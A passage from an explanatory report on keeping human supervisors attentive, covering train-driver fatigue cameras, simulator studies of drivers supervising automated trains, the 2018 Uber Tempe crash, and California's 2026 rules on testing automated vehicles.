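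Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events between April 2018 and February 2019, and 167 between April 2019 and January 2020, after the operator had used the data to redesign drivers' shifts. The monthly rate fell by 52%. Stewart's letter gives the reduction in microsleep and drowsiness events as 44%, which may be a mistake, because 167 is 44% *of* 382. Emergency braking due to driver error also fell by 52%.

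The operator supplied these figures, and the main one comes from the device being evaluated. If Guardian misses some microsleeps, neither total includes them. The drop in emergency braking is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the camera, but new shifts, new signs and more cautious drivers could all have contributed. The figures support the view that the tramway as a whole managed fatigue better, and the largest benefit may have come from what managers learned about shifts rather than from the shaking seats.

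The operator also reported that no safety incident had followed a Guardian alert. This is very weak evidence about overturning, because the operator's own risk assessment put the frequency of overturning at only once in 125 years.

The regulator accepted Croydon's response partly because the tramway had also installed a speed control, a simple form of train protection, at 13 high-risk places. A beacon in the track triggers the brakes if a tram exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater.

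Croydon still uses the cameras. Seeing Machines (2026) reports an upgrade to a third generation of Guardian with "predictive fatigue capabilities". In *Croydon Tramlink & Guardian*, the company claims that fatigue-related events have fallen by 86% since 2017 and that the data have led to early diagnoses of sleep apnoea and diabetes. The manufacturer benefits from such figures, and the count could also have fallen because the software or the definition of an event changed. After Sandilands, Edinburgh Trams instead looked for a wearable device that would warn controllers as a driver became more tired, according to correspondence published by ORR.

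### Drivers' objections

The Croydon drivers' union called for strikes over the cameras. Mok reports that drivers complained of headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision, which they attributed to the infrared light. Seeing Machines denied that the light posed any health risk. The union argued that the operator should first deal with long shifts. Fatigue events fell after the shifts changed, which lends some support to the union's argument. A main-line driver told Mok that the device felt like surveillance.

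Croydon Council minutes record that the unions later came to support Guardian, that staff talked more openly about fatigue, and that drivers reported less back pain because their posture had improved. The openness matters because, before the accident, some drivers had braked hard to control their speed at Sandilands and told no one, fearing how managers would react.

Managers could undo this by how they use the recordings. Mok argues that employers should agree not to use them for discipline or performance management, whereas Stewart notes that Croydon handles fatigue events through its performance procedures. If drivers expect punishment, they have a reason to cover the camera, dispute its alarms or hide their tiredness.

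### Eyes open, attention elsewhere

Closed eyes are good evidence that a driver isn't attending to the line, but a driver with open eyes may not be attending either. Mok's system would not detect what road researchers call highway hypnosis, in which a person drives a familiar route for some time and remembers none of it. A camera might well have woken the Sandilands driver in time if he had a microsleep with his eyes closed, but it would probably have done nothing if his eyes were open and he wasn't paying attention.

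A camera can also record where a driver is looking, but a fixed time limit for looking away from the track works poorly on trains. A driver using ETCS has good reason to watch the cab display, and a driver who looks straight ahead may still miss the colour of a signal. Judging whether a glance was adequate would require information about what the driver should have been looking at, and even that would not show what the driver had understood.

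Nine days before the Sandilands accident, another driver took the same curve at more than 45 km/h, close to the speed at which a tram would overturn. He had mistaken his position in the tunnel and braked too late. A camera would probably have shown him awake and facing forward.

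## Drivers who supervise an automated train

Under Grade of Automation 2 (GoA2), the system controls the train and the driver supervises it. Of the jobs in a train's cab, this is the closest to an automation monitor's.

Railways number the grades by how much of the work the system takes over.

| Grade | What controls the speed | Who is on the train to deal with problems |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | The driver, with train protection in the background | The driver |
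| GoA2 | The system | A driver in the cab |
| GoA3 | The system | An attendant, who need not be in the cab |
| GoA4 | The system | Nobody |

On a typical GoA2 metro, the driver closes the doors and presses a button to leave, and the system drives the train to the next station and stops it at the platform. Between stations, the driver watches the track and instruments, deals with faults, and takes over if the system cannot continue. London's Victoria line has worked in roughly this way since it opened in 1968. Many cities now have driverless metros, but *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system* explains that main lines and freight are harder to automate because their layouts are more complex and more exposed to outside influences. Automatic trains on those lines may therefore still have a driver to supervise them.

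Stopping distance limits what this driver can achieve by watching the track. At the emergency braking rate used earlier (1.2 metres per second squared), a train needs about 820 metres to stop from 160 km/h and 2.9 km from 300 km/h. A driver who sees a car on the line 500 metres ahead cannot stop in time from either speed, however attentive. Watching the track can prevent a collision only where trains run more slowly or the driver can see further.

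### Relief or boredom

Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, suggest that automating speed control might help drivers notice problems sooner by leaving them more mental capacity for monitoring, but could also make them bored or complacent and so slower to notice. Robinson and colleagues raised the same concern about boredom and complacency in driving without automation, since drivers on some services make few control movements.

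If automation frees attention, drivers should notice more problems when supervising an automated train than when driving manually, from the start of a run. If it removes the activity that kept them alert, they should get worse at noticing problems as the run goes on, and faster than manual drivers do. Both could be true of the same driver, who might be relieved to have less to do at first but bored after many hours of supervising.

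### Two experiments on one simulator

In the 1990s, MIT researchers ran two experiments on a high-speed train simulator at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory. Lanzilotta and Sheridan trained 12 students for six hours each. Each student then drove for three sessions of three hours: one manually, one with cruise control and automatic station stops, and one with full automation. During the sessions, brakes or motors failed and vehicles blocked level crossings.

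The results supported neither account. The students responded to the blocked crossings about equally fast in all three conditions, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the emergencies. But their response times to brake and motor failures were significantly more variable with partial automation than in the other two conditions. Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggested that students using cruise control looked outside more and at the instruments less.

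Those students faced about six failures in each 45-minute trip, which may have been enough to keep them alert. Marinakos (1997) cut the number to about two in the thesis *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability*. The Federal Railroad Administration republished the results in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005), so the thesis and the report are one piece of evidence.

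Marinakos analysed data from 12 people, mostly MIT students, who had three hours of training. Each drove three simulated 45-minute round trips, one manually, one with cruise control and one with full automation. Participants had to notice two kinds of fault. In one, the current to a motor was cut, and they had 12 seconds to notice the dead gauge. In the other, a bearing heated up at an abnormal rate, and they had 20 seconds. On nearly every trip, a car also stalled on a level crossing where the speed limit was 100 km/h. At intervals, Marinakos paused the simulation, blanked the displays and asked about the speed, the train's position and the state of the equipment.

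| | Manual | Cruise control | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults noticed | 21 of 28 (75%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| First and last 15 minutes | 89%, 67% | 67%, 60% | 89%, 78% |
| False alarms | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average error in stating the speed | 5.7 mph | 4.0 mph | 7.7 mph |
| Average distance from the car after stopping | About 130 m | About 80 m | About 80 m |
| Collisions with the car | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

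The speed errors and stopping distances are averages of the individual results in the 2005 report. The number of collisions under cruise control is uncertain because the report marks a second collision but also lists how far short of the car that train stopped.

### Noticing a problem and taking over

Participants noticed the most faults under full automation and the fewest under cruise control, so detection did not simply decline as automation increased. Under full automation, they were also better at stating the bearing temperature, the train's position and the state of the motors. One participant described using the spare time for "systematically checking all the information". These findings favour the view that automation frees attention.

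However, the advantage over manual driving was very small, at 22 faults against 21. A researcher would need more than 600 faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference of that size. The false alarms also suggest that participants under full automation were more willing to report a fault rather than better at recognising one. Marinakos and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions in how well participants told faults from normal readings.

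Cruise control did worst, probably because of its design. Participants had to set the speed with awkward keyboard keys, so they kept checking the speedometer. Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggested nearly the opposite, that participants using cruise control looked outside. Whichever account is right about full automation, a partly automated system that is hard to use can take more attention than manual driving.

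Participants, however, stopped about 50 metres further from the stalled car when they were driving manually. At 100 km/h, this corresponds to braking about 1.8 seconds earlier, if they braked equally hard. The differences are significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test, which assumes that automation could not have helped.

Marinakos and colleagues think that participants under full automation may have seen the car just as early but then had to find out their speed before deciding how hard to brake. Participants did misjudge their speed most under full automation, but the test behind that finding assumes that the researchers had predicted the order of the three conditions, with the smallest errors under cruise control. Friedman's test, which assumes no order, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the same data. The explanation also fails for cruise control, because participants knew their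 speed best in that condition and still stopped as close to the car as they did under full automation.

One participant's remark suggests another reason. Once the speed was set, this person let go of the controls and looked at other things, then "had to jump from passively driving to actively driving" when a car appeared. Ten of the twelve participants said full automation was the least work, but nine found it the most stressful and eight preferred to drive manually.

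Automation may therefore help a person notice a problem and still delay the response. What matters for safety is the product of the two:

P(problem dealt with) = P(noticed) × P(acted on in time, if noticed)

In the experiment, drivers noticed 75% of problems when driving and 81% when supervising. If they acted in time on 95% of the problems they noticed when driving and 85% when supervising (these two figures are invented), they would deal with 71% of all problems when driving and 69% when supervising. The slower takeover would cancel the gain in attention.

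### Forty students and a failed signal

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012), in *Level of automation*, used a simpler simulator and a longer run. They divided 40 students among four levels of automation and made a signal fail once in the first 10 minutes and once after 60 minutes. They measured how far the train was from the failure when the student began emergency braking.

| Level | Equipment | Result |
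|---|---|---|
| None | Manual driving | The basis for comparison |
| Low | Signals shown in the cab | A trend towards better performance than manual |
| Intermediate | Signals shown in the cab, and intervention if the train went too fast | Similar to manual |
| High | Autopilot | The worst |

In a preliminary report with the same title, Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2008) had predicted that vigilance would be poorest, and would decline most over time, at the higher levels of automation. The autopilot group fitted this prediction, with the poorest average performance and the only trend towards doing worse after an hour. The other groups did not fit it, because adding equipment to a train that the student still drove did no apparent harm, and showing the signals in the cab may have helped. The change from driving to supervising seems to have mattered more than the amount of equipment.

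This is the best experimental support for the boredom account, but each group had about ten students, so the trends could be due to chance. Late braking under autopilot is also hard to interpret, because the student may not have been watching, may have seen the failed signal and waited for the autopilot to respond, or may have been slow to take the controls. Spring and colleagues interpret it as poor vigilance, but the Volpe results suggest that people can be slow to act on something they have noticed.

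Run length may explain part of the difference between the experiments. The last fault in Marinakos's experiment came within 45 minutes, while the Marburg researchers had needed 160 minutes in a dark chamber to make people reliably drowsy. But Lanzilotta and Sheridan's students supervised for three hours and were not significantly slower than when they drove, although they had frequent failures to deal with.

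If inactivity is the problem, giving the supervisor something to do should help. Spring, McIntosh and Baysari (2009), in *Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation*, planned to test this by giving autopilot supervisors 60 vigilance prompts in 70 minutes. One group would press a single button at a tone. Another would choose among nine numbered buttons to answer arithmetic questions based on the coming speed signs and signals. They expected the prompts to improve vigilance. The comparison is well chosen because the single button provides only activity, while the questions also make the supervisor look at the line. If only the questions improved vigilance, that would suggest activity alone is not enough.

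### Professional drivers

In *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) studied 26 qualified train drivers in a simulator, in manual and automated driving over two hours, and found that fatigue increased significantly. This increase alone doesn't favour either account, since manual drivers tire too. Fatigue would have to rise faster under automation to support the boredom account.

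Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich cite that study for their view that pure monitoring leads to monotony and fatigue. They recommend that drivers under GoA2 alternate between supervising and driving during a shift. This would break up the monotony and keep drivers in practice for taking over. While driving manually, they would still make the usual errors, but train protection would catch many of them.

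Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich also cite evidence that drivers using ETCS watch the cab display more than the track. Attention that automation frees may therefore go to the screen, as it did at Volpe, where participants under full automation improved most on the instruments. This is only partly a benefit for a driver who must still look for people and obstacles on the line.

Other recent studies cannot show whether supervising is worse than driving. The sensor study by Bosch and colleagues included no manual runs. In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues tested 43 train drivers, but told them to drive as well as react to objects on the track. Reaction times depended on the object's size, its contrast with the background and the train's speed. These results provide a standard that an automatic obstacle detector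 should meet. They also show how well drivers react when they are driving and expect objects. Drivers would probably do worse while supervising an uneventful run.

Results from students may overstate the benefits of automation. After three hours of training, a student has to think about every change of speed, so automating that task frees much of their attention. An experienced driver does much of it by habit and has less to gain. The Marburg experiments also give some reason to doubt that professionals resist boredom better, because the train drivers there dozed more than the truck drivers. However, a professional knows the route and has years of practice looking for particular hazards at particular places, which students in a simulator lack.

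### Years without a failure

Marinakos told the participants to expect about two faults per trip and paid them for noticing faults. A driver in service isn't told how many faults to expect. If the automation needed the driver to intervene once in 500 hours (an invented figure), someone supervising it for 25 hours a week would wait about 20 weeks between failures. Participants may have adjusted to what they were told even within 45 minutes. They raised no false alarms in the last third of any trip, perhaps because many had already seen the two faults they expected.

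The automation in that experiment also never failed. The faults were in motors and bearings, which participants had no reason to think the autopilot handled. Marinakos and colleagues warn that a failure of the train control system itself could be much harder to notice, because people come to trust equipment that has always worked. They cite experiments on cars with adaptive cruise control, in which drivers had more collisions when the system failed than when they drove manually. A run of a few hours cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over years of service, though it can show whether supervising is tiring.

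Drivers have supervised automated metro trains for years, but metro safety records are poor evidence about drivers' attention. A GoA2 metro usually has train protection throughout, no level crossings and often long stretches of tunnel, so the driver seldom has to prevent an accident. A driver who never looked up might have the same record as an attentive one. Comparing a line's record before and after automation doesn't solve this problem, because the railway often replaces the signalling and train protection at the same time. Metro drivers also operate the doors every couple of minutes, which drivers supervising long-distance trains would not do.

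A failure on London's Jubilee line shows what can happen when such a driver has to intervene. On 1 September 2018 a train running automatically stopped at Finchley Road, and some of its doors opened without a command. The driver could not open or close any doors with the controls, probably because the control system was overloaded. RAIB's *Report 06/2019 Finchley Road* (2019) describes how the train then travelled to the next station with ten doorways open. The journey took 56 seconds, and the train reached 62 km/h. None of the roughly 30 passengers on board fell out.

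The driver had noticed the fault and was trying to fix it. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that the driver had never faced this situation before, and that his attempts to fix the fault led him to isolate a safety circuit and move off without checking that the doors were closed. Railway Technology reports that RAIB thought the sudden increase in workload after the low workload of automatic operation had probably influenced the driver, along with fatigue or low blood sugar. RAIB also thought that training had not prepared drivers for such a change.

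This resembles the stalled car at Volpe more than the failed signal in the experiment by Spring and colleagues. The difficulty arose when the driver went from having little to do to having a great deal to do, and a device that checked whether the driver was awake would not have detected a problem. RAIB recommended measures to help with that transition, and its *Recommendation Status Report* (2024) lists fault-finding practice in simulators and quick reference guides for the cab. London Underground has told the regulator that it has completed the work.

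## How far the railway record applies to safety drivers of automated road vehicles

A safety driver has much the same task as the driver of a GoA2 train, so an employer looking for a way to keep safety drivers attentive could treat the railways' experience with vigilance devices as a precedent. The argument would run like this:

- Train drivers and safety drivers both spend long uneventful periods watching for rare events that need a prompt response.
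- A driver can satisfy a periodic response check without paying attention to the way ahead.
- Practice makes this easier.
- Road vehicles have used checks of the same kind.
- Such checks will therefore not, by themselves, make sure that a safety driver is paying attention.

The conclusion is compatible with evidence that an alarm sometimes wakes a driver, since it doesn't imply that the checks are useless. But the argument could fail if the jobs of train driver and safety driver differ in relevant ways. A fatal crash during Uber's testing in 2018 shows several differences.

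### The Tempe crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Car | Safety driver |
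|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travelling at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a curve, 74 m from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision but holds back its brakes | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back its brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
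| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it ignored where she had been. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although safety drivers met them routinely. When a collision was imminent, the software suppressed hard braking for a second, partly so that the safety driver could take over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether.

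The design therefore depended on the safety driver, and Uber had few ways of checking on her. Uber required safety drivers to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. A camera recorded her face, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to note unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who did it on a tablet. This let Uber run more cars with the same staff. The Volvo's own system for detecting driver alertness was off whenever Uber's software was in control.

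The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She had three weeks' training, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

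The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, after allowing for the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. The margin was larger when measured by distance, because at the braking rate the police measured, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. The safety driver looked up at almost exactly the moment when even instant full braking would have been too late.

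### Whether the two jobs are alike

A safety driver in a city has plenty to look at, and an immature system may need help several times an hour. This work is very different from that of the train driver at Jumperkine, who passed 33 green signals in a row. The two jobs become more alike as the automated system improves, because the safety driver has to intervene less often. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when automation seldom fails. The resemblance is probably closest for safety drivers in automated trucks, who may supervise hours of motorway driving at night.

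Most train drivers drive manually, but their record is still relevant to people who supervise automation. Supervising gives a person less to do, so if manual drivers can respond to a device without paying attention, there is little reason to expect supervisors to do better. A supervisor also makes no throttle movements that could restart an American alerter's timer, so they would have to answer every prompt with the button.

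Evidence from car simulators suggests that supervising an automated car is more tiring than driving manually. In *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), 28 volunteers spent an hour doing each. Their eyes were closed for more of the time while supervising, and their alpha, beta and theta brain waves were stronger. All these measures rose over time in both conditions. The eye closures are easier to interpret than the brain waves, because studies of train drivers disagree about which way brain waves change with fatigue. The volunteers came from a university's online forum and were 27 years old on average, so they may not represent trained safety drivers.

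Scanlon and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues measured performance over 40 minutes. Both drivers and supervisors detected fewer hazards as time went on, but only the supervisors became worse at distinguishing hazards from harmless events. The train experiments at Volpe did not show such a clear disadvantage for supervisors, so how much supervision harms attention probably depends on the task.

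Tiredness doesn't explain the Tempe crash, however. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since the safety driver last took control. She was awake but watching her phone. The closest railway case in this respect is Darrine, although that driver missed the signal while doing something the job required. Monotony can make people drowsy or lead them to seek entertainment, and a device designed to detect drowsiness may not prevent phone use.

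### Hands on the wheel

Uber had no timed response check, so the Tempe crash is not an example of one failing. But the safety driver did respond to a prompt nineteen minutes before the crash, when the car alerted her that its automation was disengaging. She took control within 3 seconds and switched the automation on again ten seconds later. If the car had required her to press a button every 30 seconds, she could very probably have done so on time without taking her eyes off the phone.

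Cars on sale to the public provide more direct evidence. Many can steer and keep their distance from the car in front but need the driver to supervise. Some manufacturers check on the driver by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car displays a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually slow down or switch the automation off.

The sequence of warnings resembles that of a timed vigilance device, but a hand resting on the wheel is closer to a foot on a dead-man's pedal, because a steady force satisfies the sensor. The sensor therefore has the same weakness as the pedal at Waterfall. Some owners have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand, much as drivers in New South Wales wedged flagsticks against the pedal.

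A driver can also touch the wheel just long enough to stop the warnings and then let go. In a fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's data showed that it had steered for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. When the warnings escalated, he touched the wheel for a few seconds and they stopped. The NTSB included inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause, as it did for a 2018 crash at Culver City, California. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether the driver was engaged.

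Those drivers were car owners, whereas a paid safety driver has training and a supervisor. The Tempe crash shows that training is not enough when supervisors rarely check on drivers, but it doesn't show how a professional would behave under close supervision.

The claim that practice makes automatic responding easier has the weakest support, because it relies heavily on one Marburg experiment in a silent chamber, with only twelve train drivers and twelve truck drivers. But the conclusion does not depend on this claim. In separate Marburg road experiments, people with no training on the Sifa kept operating it satisfactorily while driving cars at night, even as their driving got worse. If beginners can do this, practice affects only how quickly the problem develops.

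### Five seconds and sixty-five seconds

Road hazards develop in much less time than the intervals used by railway vigilance devices. The table shows the time within which each check sounds an alarm or takes action.

| Check | Time | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 2 seconds of looking away | 2 s | 36 m |
| Alarm after 5 seconds of looking away | 5 s | 90 m |
| Usual French tram device | 14 s | 250 m |
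| German Sifa | 35 s | 630 m |
| Present British device, as Mok counts its delay | 65 s | 1.2 km |

A car that travels for 65 seconds without an attentive driver may pass several junctions and crossings. Some hands-on-wheel reminders have been nearly as slow. When UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, first allowed cars to keep themselves centred in a lane, it permitted 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning and 30 before an audible one. The system could then stay on for another 30 seconds. At 40 mph, a car covers about 1.1 km in that minute.

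Shortening the interval doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a hazard is visible for *H* seconds before it is too late to brake, and that a driver needs *R* seconds to look up, recognise it and brake. For a prompt to make the driver look up in time for every such hazard, the interval between prompts can be no longer than

T = H − R

At Tempe, the driver had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before the impact. *H* was therefore about 2.8 seconds if measured from the end of the curve, or 4.5 seconds if measured from when the car detected the pedestrian. If *R* is 1.5 seconds, which is optimistic for someone absorbed in a television show, the prompts would have to come every 1.3 to 3 seconds. That is between 1,200 and 2,800 prompts an hour, compared with 120 for the Sifa, and no one could supervise a car while answering that many.

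A vigilance device set to a railway interval can still detect that a safety driver has collapsed or fallen deeply asleep, so that the car can stop itself, but it can't show that the driver will be watching when a pedestrian steps out.

Safety drivers also have an advantage over train drivers, because a car can stop in a much shorter distance. A train at 100 mph may need a mile to stop, so a driver who looks up when the red signal appears has usually looked up too late. A car at 40 mph can stop within about 20 metres of hard braking, so a safety driver who has looked away for ten seconds can still prevent a collision by looking back two or three seconds before it.

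### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera can detect that a driver has looked away without waiting for the next prompt, and a driver can't satisfy it by pressing a button. The railway evidence about pedals and buttons therefore doesn't apply directly to gaze monitoring. Some of the doubts about the body sensors that railways have tested don't apply either. Heart rate and brain waves are indirect signs of a driver's general state, and a heart monitor might have shown that the driver at Tempe was healthy and awake. The direction of the eyes bears on whether a driver could have seen a particular hazard.

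When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used cameras to monitor its safety drivers. If a driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. The NTSB thought that this monitoring and the return of a second person in the car began to address the failures of oversight.

Whether such a chime would have prevented the Tempe crash depends on how many seconds "several" means. The safety driver last looked down 6 seconds before the impact. With the 1.5-second response assumed above, she could have braked in time if the chime had sounded within about 3.4 seconds of her looking down, but 5 seconds would have been too late. People who take over from automation may also respond more slowly than this, as the Volpe participants did when a car appeared on the crossing.

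The earlier alarms might have mattered more. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. A camera alarm with a 3-second limit would have sounded seven times and given a supervisor good reason to call her in. At Croydon, too, the cameras may have helped most by showing managers that the shifts needed changing.

The other 16 looks were shorter than 3 seconds and would not have triggered that alarm. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for 1 second would spend 71% of the time looking at the phone without setting off the alarm. German train drivers learned to release the Sifa pedal before its lamp lit, and safety drivers might learn to glance up in a similar rhythm. This prediction is based on the railway record rather than on studies of cameras. A designer could guard against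 this habit by also limiting the total time spent looking away in each minute.

Even a driver who always faces the road may not be paying attention to it. Safety drivers have less reason than train drivers to look elsewhere, since they have no ETCS display to follow, but Uber's driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

### Hazards without signals

A safety driver's attention is harder to check than a train driver's. Signals are in known places and the railway records what they show, so it could in principle ask a driver what the last signal showed and compare the answer with the record. Pedestrians can step into the road anywhere, so a safety driver's answer about what is ahead would have to be compared with the car's own detections, which are least reliable in the situations where the driver is most needed. At Tempe, the car's software classified the pedestrian at different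 times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so a driver who correctly answered "a pedestrian" would have failed the check.

Test cars often repeat a fixed route, and Uber's fleet had driven its Tempe loop about 50,000 times. A safety driver who has seen the car handle the same junctions dozens of times has reason to expect it to do so again, even though unpredictable hazards might otherwise keep them more alert than a train driver who has seen the same signal clear every day.

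Another objection is that trains increasingly have train protection. Cars have a partial equivalent in automatic emergency braking. The Volvo at Tempe had it, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the car was driving itself. Uber and Volvo said that the radars might interfere with each other and that the braking system could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, varying the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the system could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or greatly reduce the car's speed. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take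 priority, so both systems could run together.

The Tempe crash therefore supports the lesson from railway train protection that a second system to brake the vehicle can prevent a collision without making the driver more attentive. The protection is less complete on a road. TPWS brakes a train because the signal is red, so it doesn't need to detect the train in front. Emergency braking in a car has to detect the hazard itself, and the automated system may already have failed to do that. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by using separate sensors and software, but can't remove it. While the problem remains, the driver's attention will matter more in a test car than on a fully protected railway.

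### What testers must do in 2026

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB addressed most of its recommendations to governments. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require a safety assessment from every company testing on public roads. NHTSA would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of the safety driver. At the time these assessments were voluntary, and NHTSA's guidance only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the driver's engagement. Sixteen companies had submitted assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive drivers before allowing tests.

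Pennsylvania had already responded to the crash. In guidance issued in July 2018, it asked for measures against fatigue and inattention and, for tests above 25 mph, either a second person in the front seat or extra training for a driver working alone. All the companies testing there in 2019 used two people. At Beresfield and Red Oak, two people both failed to notice a hazard, but neither crew member was specifically responsible for monitoring the other's attention. In the road crash, a colleague would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show.

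On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that open the state to heavy automated trucks. The California DMV calls the rules the most comprehensive in the country (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must test with a safety driver before they test without one. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

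California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the surroundings, supervise the vehicle and its automation, and be able to take over immediately. In the terms used for train drivers, the test driver must be present, attentive and ready to act correctly. A company still needs a way to find out whether the driver is fulfilling this duty.

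The rules address that problem partly through the company's management. Each applicant must describe its *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover the company's safety management system, with examples of incidents detected and how the company responded, and its procedures for finding their root causes. The NTSB had recommended a safety management system to Uber, which had no safety department or safety plan at the time of the crash. Manufacturers must also train their test drivers. The 2024 version of *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires them to give the state a course outline.

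Railways had little visible influence on the response to Tempe. When the NTSB reviewed evidence that people monitor automation poorly, it cited industrial control rooms, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. The review included no railway accidents, although the NTSB had investigated those at Red Oak and Hoxie. Uber took its new fatigue policy from the trucking industry and hired a manager from aviation to lead its operational safety team. California based the contents of its safety case on the work of an automated vehicle industry group.

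### Counting missed interventions

The way railways count failures may be more useful for automated road vehicles than the way they prompt drivers. A signal passed at danger (SPAD) is easy to count because the signal establishes beforehand what the driver should do, and it is counted whether or not anyone is hurt. Britain can therefore learn from about 300 SPADs a year, even though collisions are rare.

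For a safety driver, the nearest equivalent of a SPAD would be a missed intervention, in which the driver needed to act but didn't do so in time. For years California instead required companies to report *disengagements*, the occasions when the car or the driver switched the automation off. A disengagement by the driver is usually an intervention the driver made, often only as a precaution. The NTSB cites criticism by Koopman and Osyk that a company could reduce its count by letting the automation stay on in riskier situations, whereas a railway can't reduce SPADs by encouraging its drivers to brake less.

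California's 2026 rules ended disengagement reporting, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company that applies to change the conditions of its driverless testing must now report three kinds of event from the previous year: crashes, certain braking events, and system failures that prevented the automation from driving reliably.

The new category of system failure is more relevant to safety, but it covers a failure only if the test driver takes over in response. Suppose the automation fails to detect a cyclist while the safety driver is looking at a phone, and the cyclist swerves out of the way. The event isn't a reportable failure because the driver didn't take over, and if the car didn't brake hard, it probably won't appear as a braking event either. A railway with the same rule would record the times drivers stopped after the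 signalling failed, but not the signals they passed at danger.

The state had also proposed that companies explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. It dropped the proposal after considering the burden on companies, though it can still ask about any incident. British train operators, by contrast, record the causes of SPADs in their national database.

Crash reports can't fill the gap during a short test programme. Suppose that a car needs its safety driver once every 1,000 miles, that the driver misses one intervention in ten, and that one missed intervention in ten leads to a crash (all invented figures). Over the 50,000 miles that California requires, the driver would miss about five interventions. But the chance of no crash at all would be

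0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The company would more likely than not finish the phase with a clean record and move on to testing without a driver. Counting missed interventions would have revealed the problem.

A company making such a count would have to decide afterwards what the driver should have done, because there was no signal to define it. It could replay its recordings with newer software, find moments when the car was heading for a collision, and check the inward-facing camera to see where the driver was looking and when they reached for the controls. Uber did part of this after Tempe. It reran the crash with later software and found that the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But newer software can miss the same hazards as the old software, and reviewers who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee.

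Safety drivers are unlikely to report their own lapses if they expect dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 of its safety drivers had broken its phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. It usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation, and it kept no record of checks that found nothing, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was. FreightCorp's SPAD reports before Beresfield had a similar gap. A company that wants a reliable count needs to review a random sample of its recordings and note how many hours it watched.
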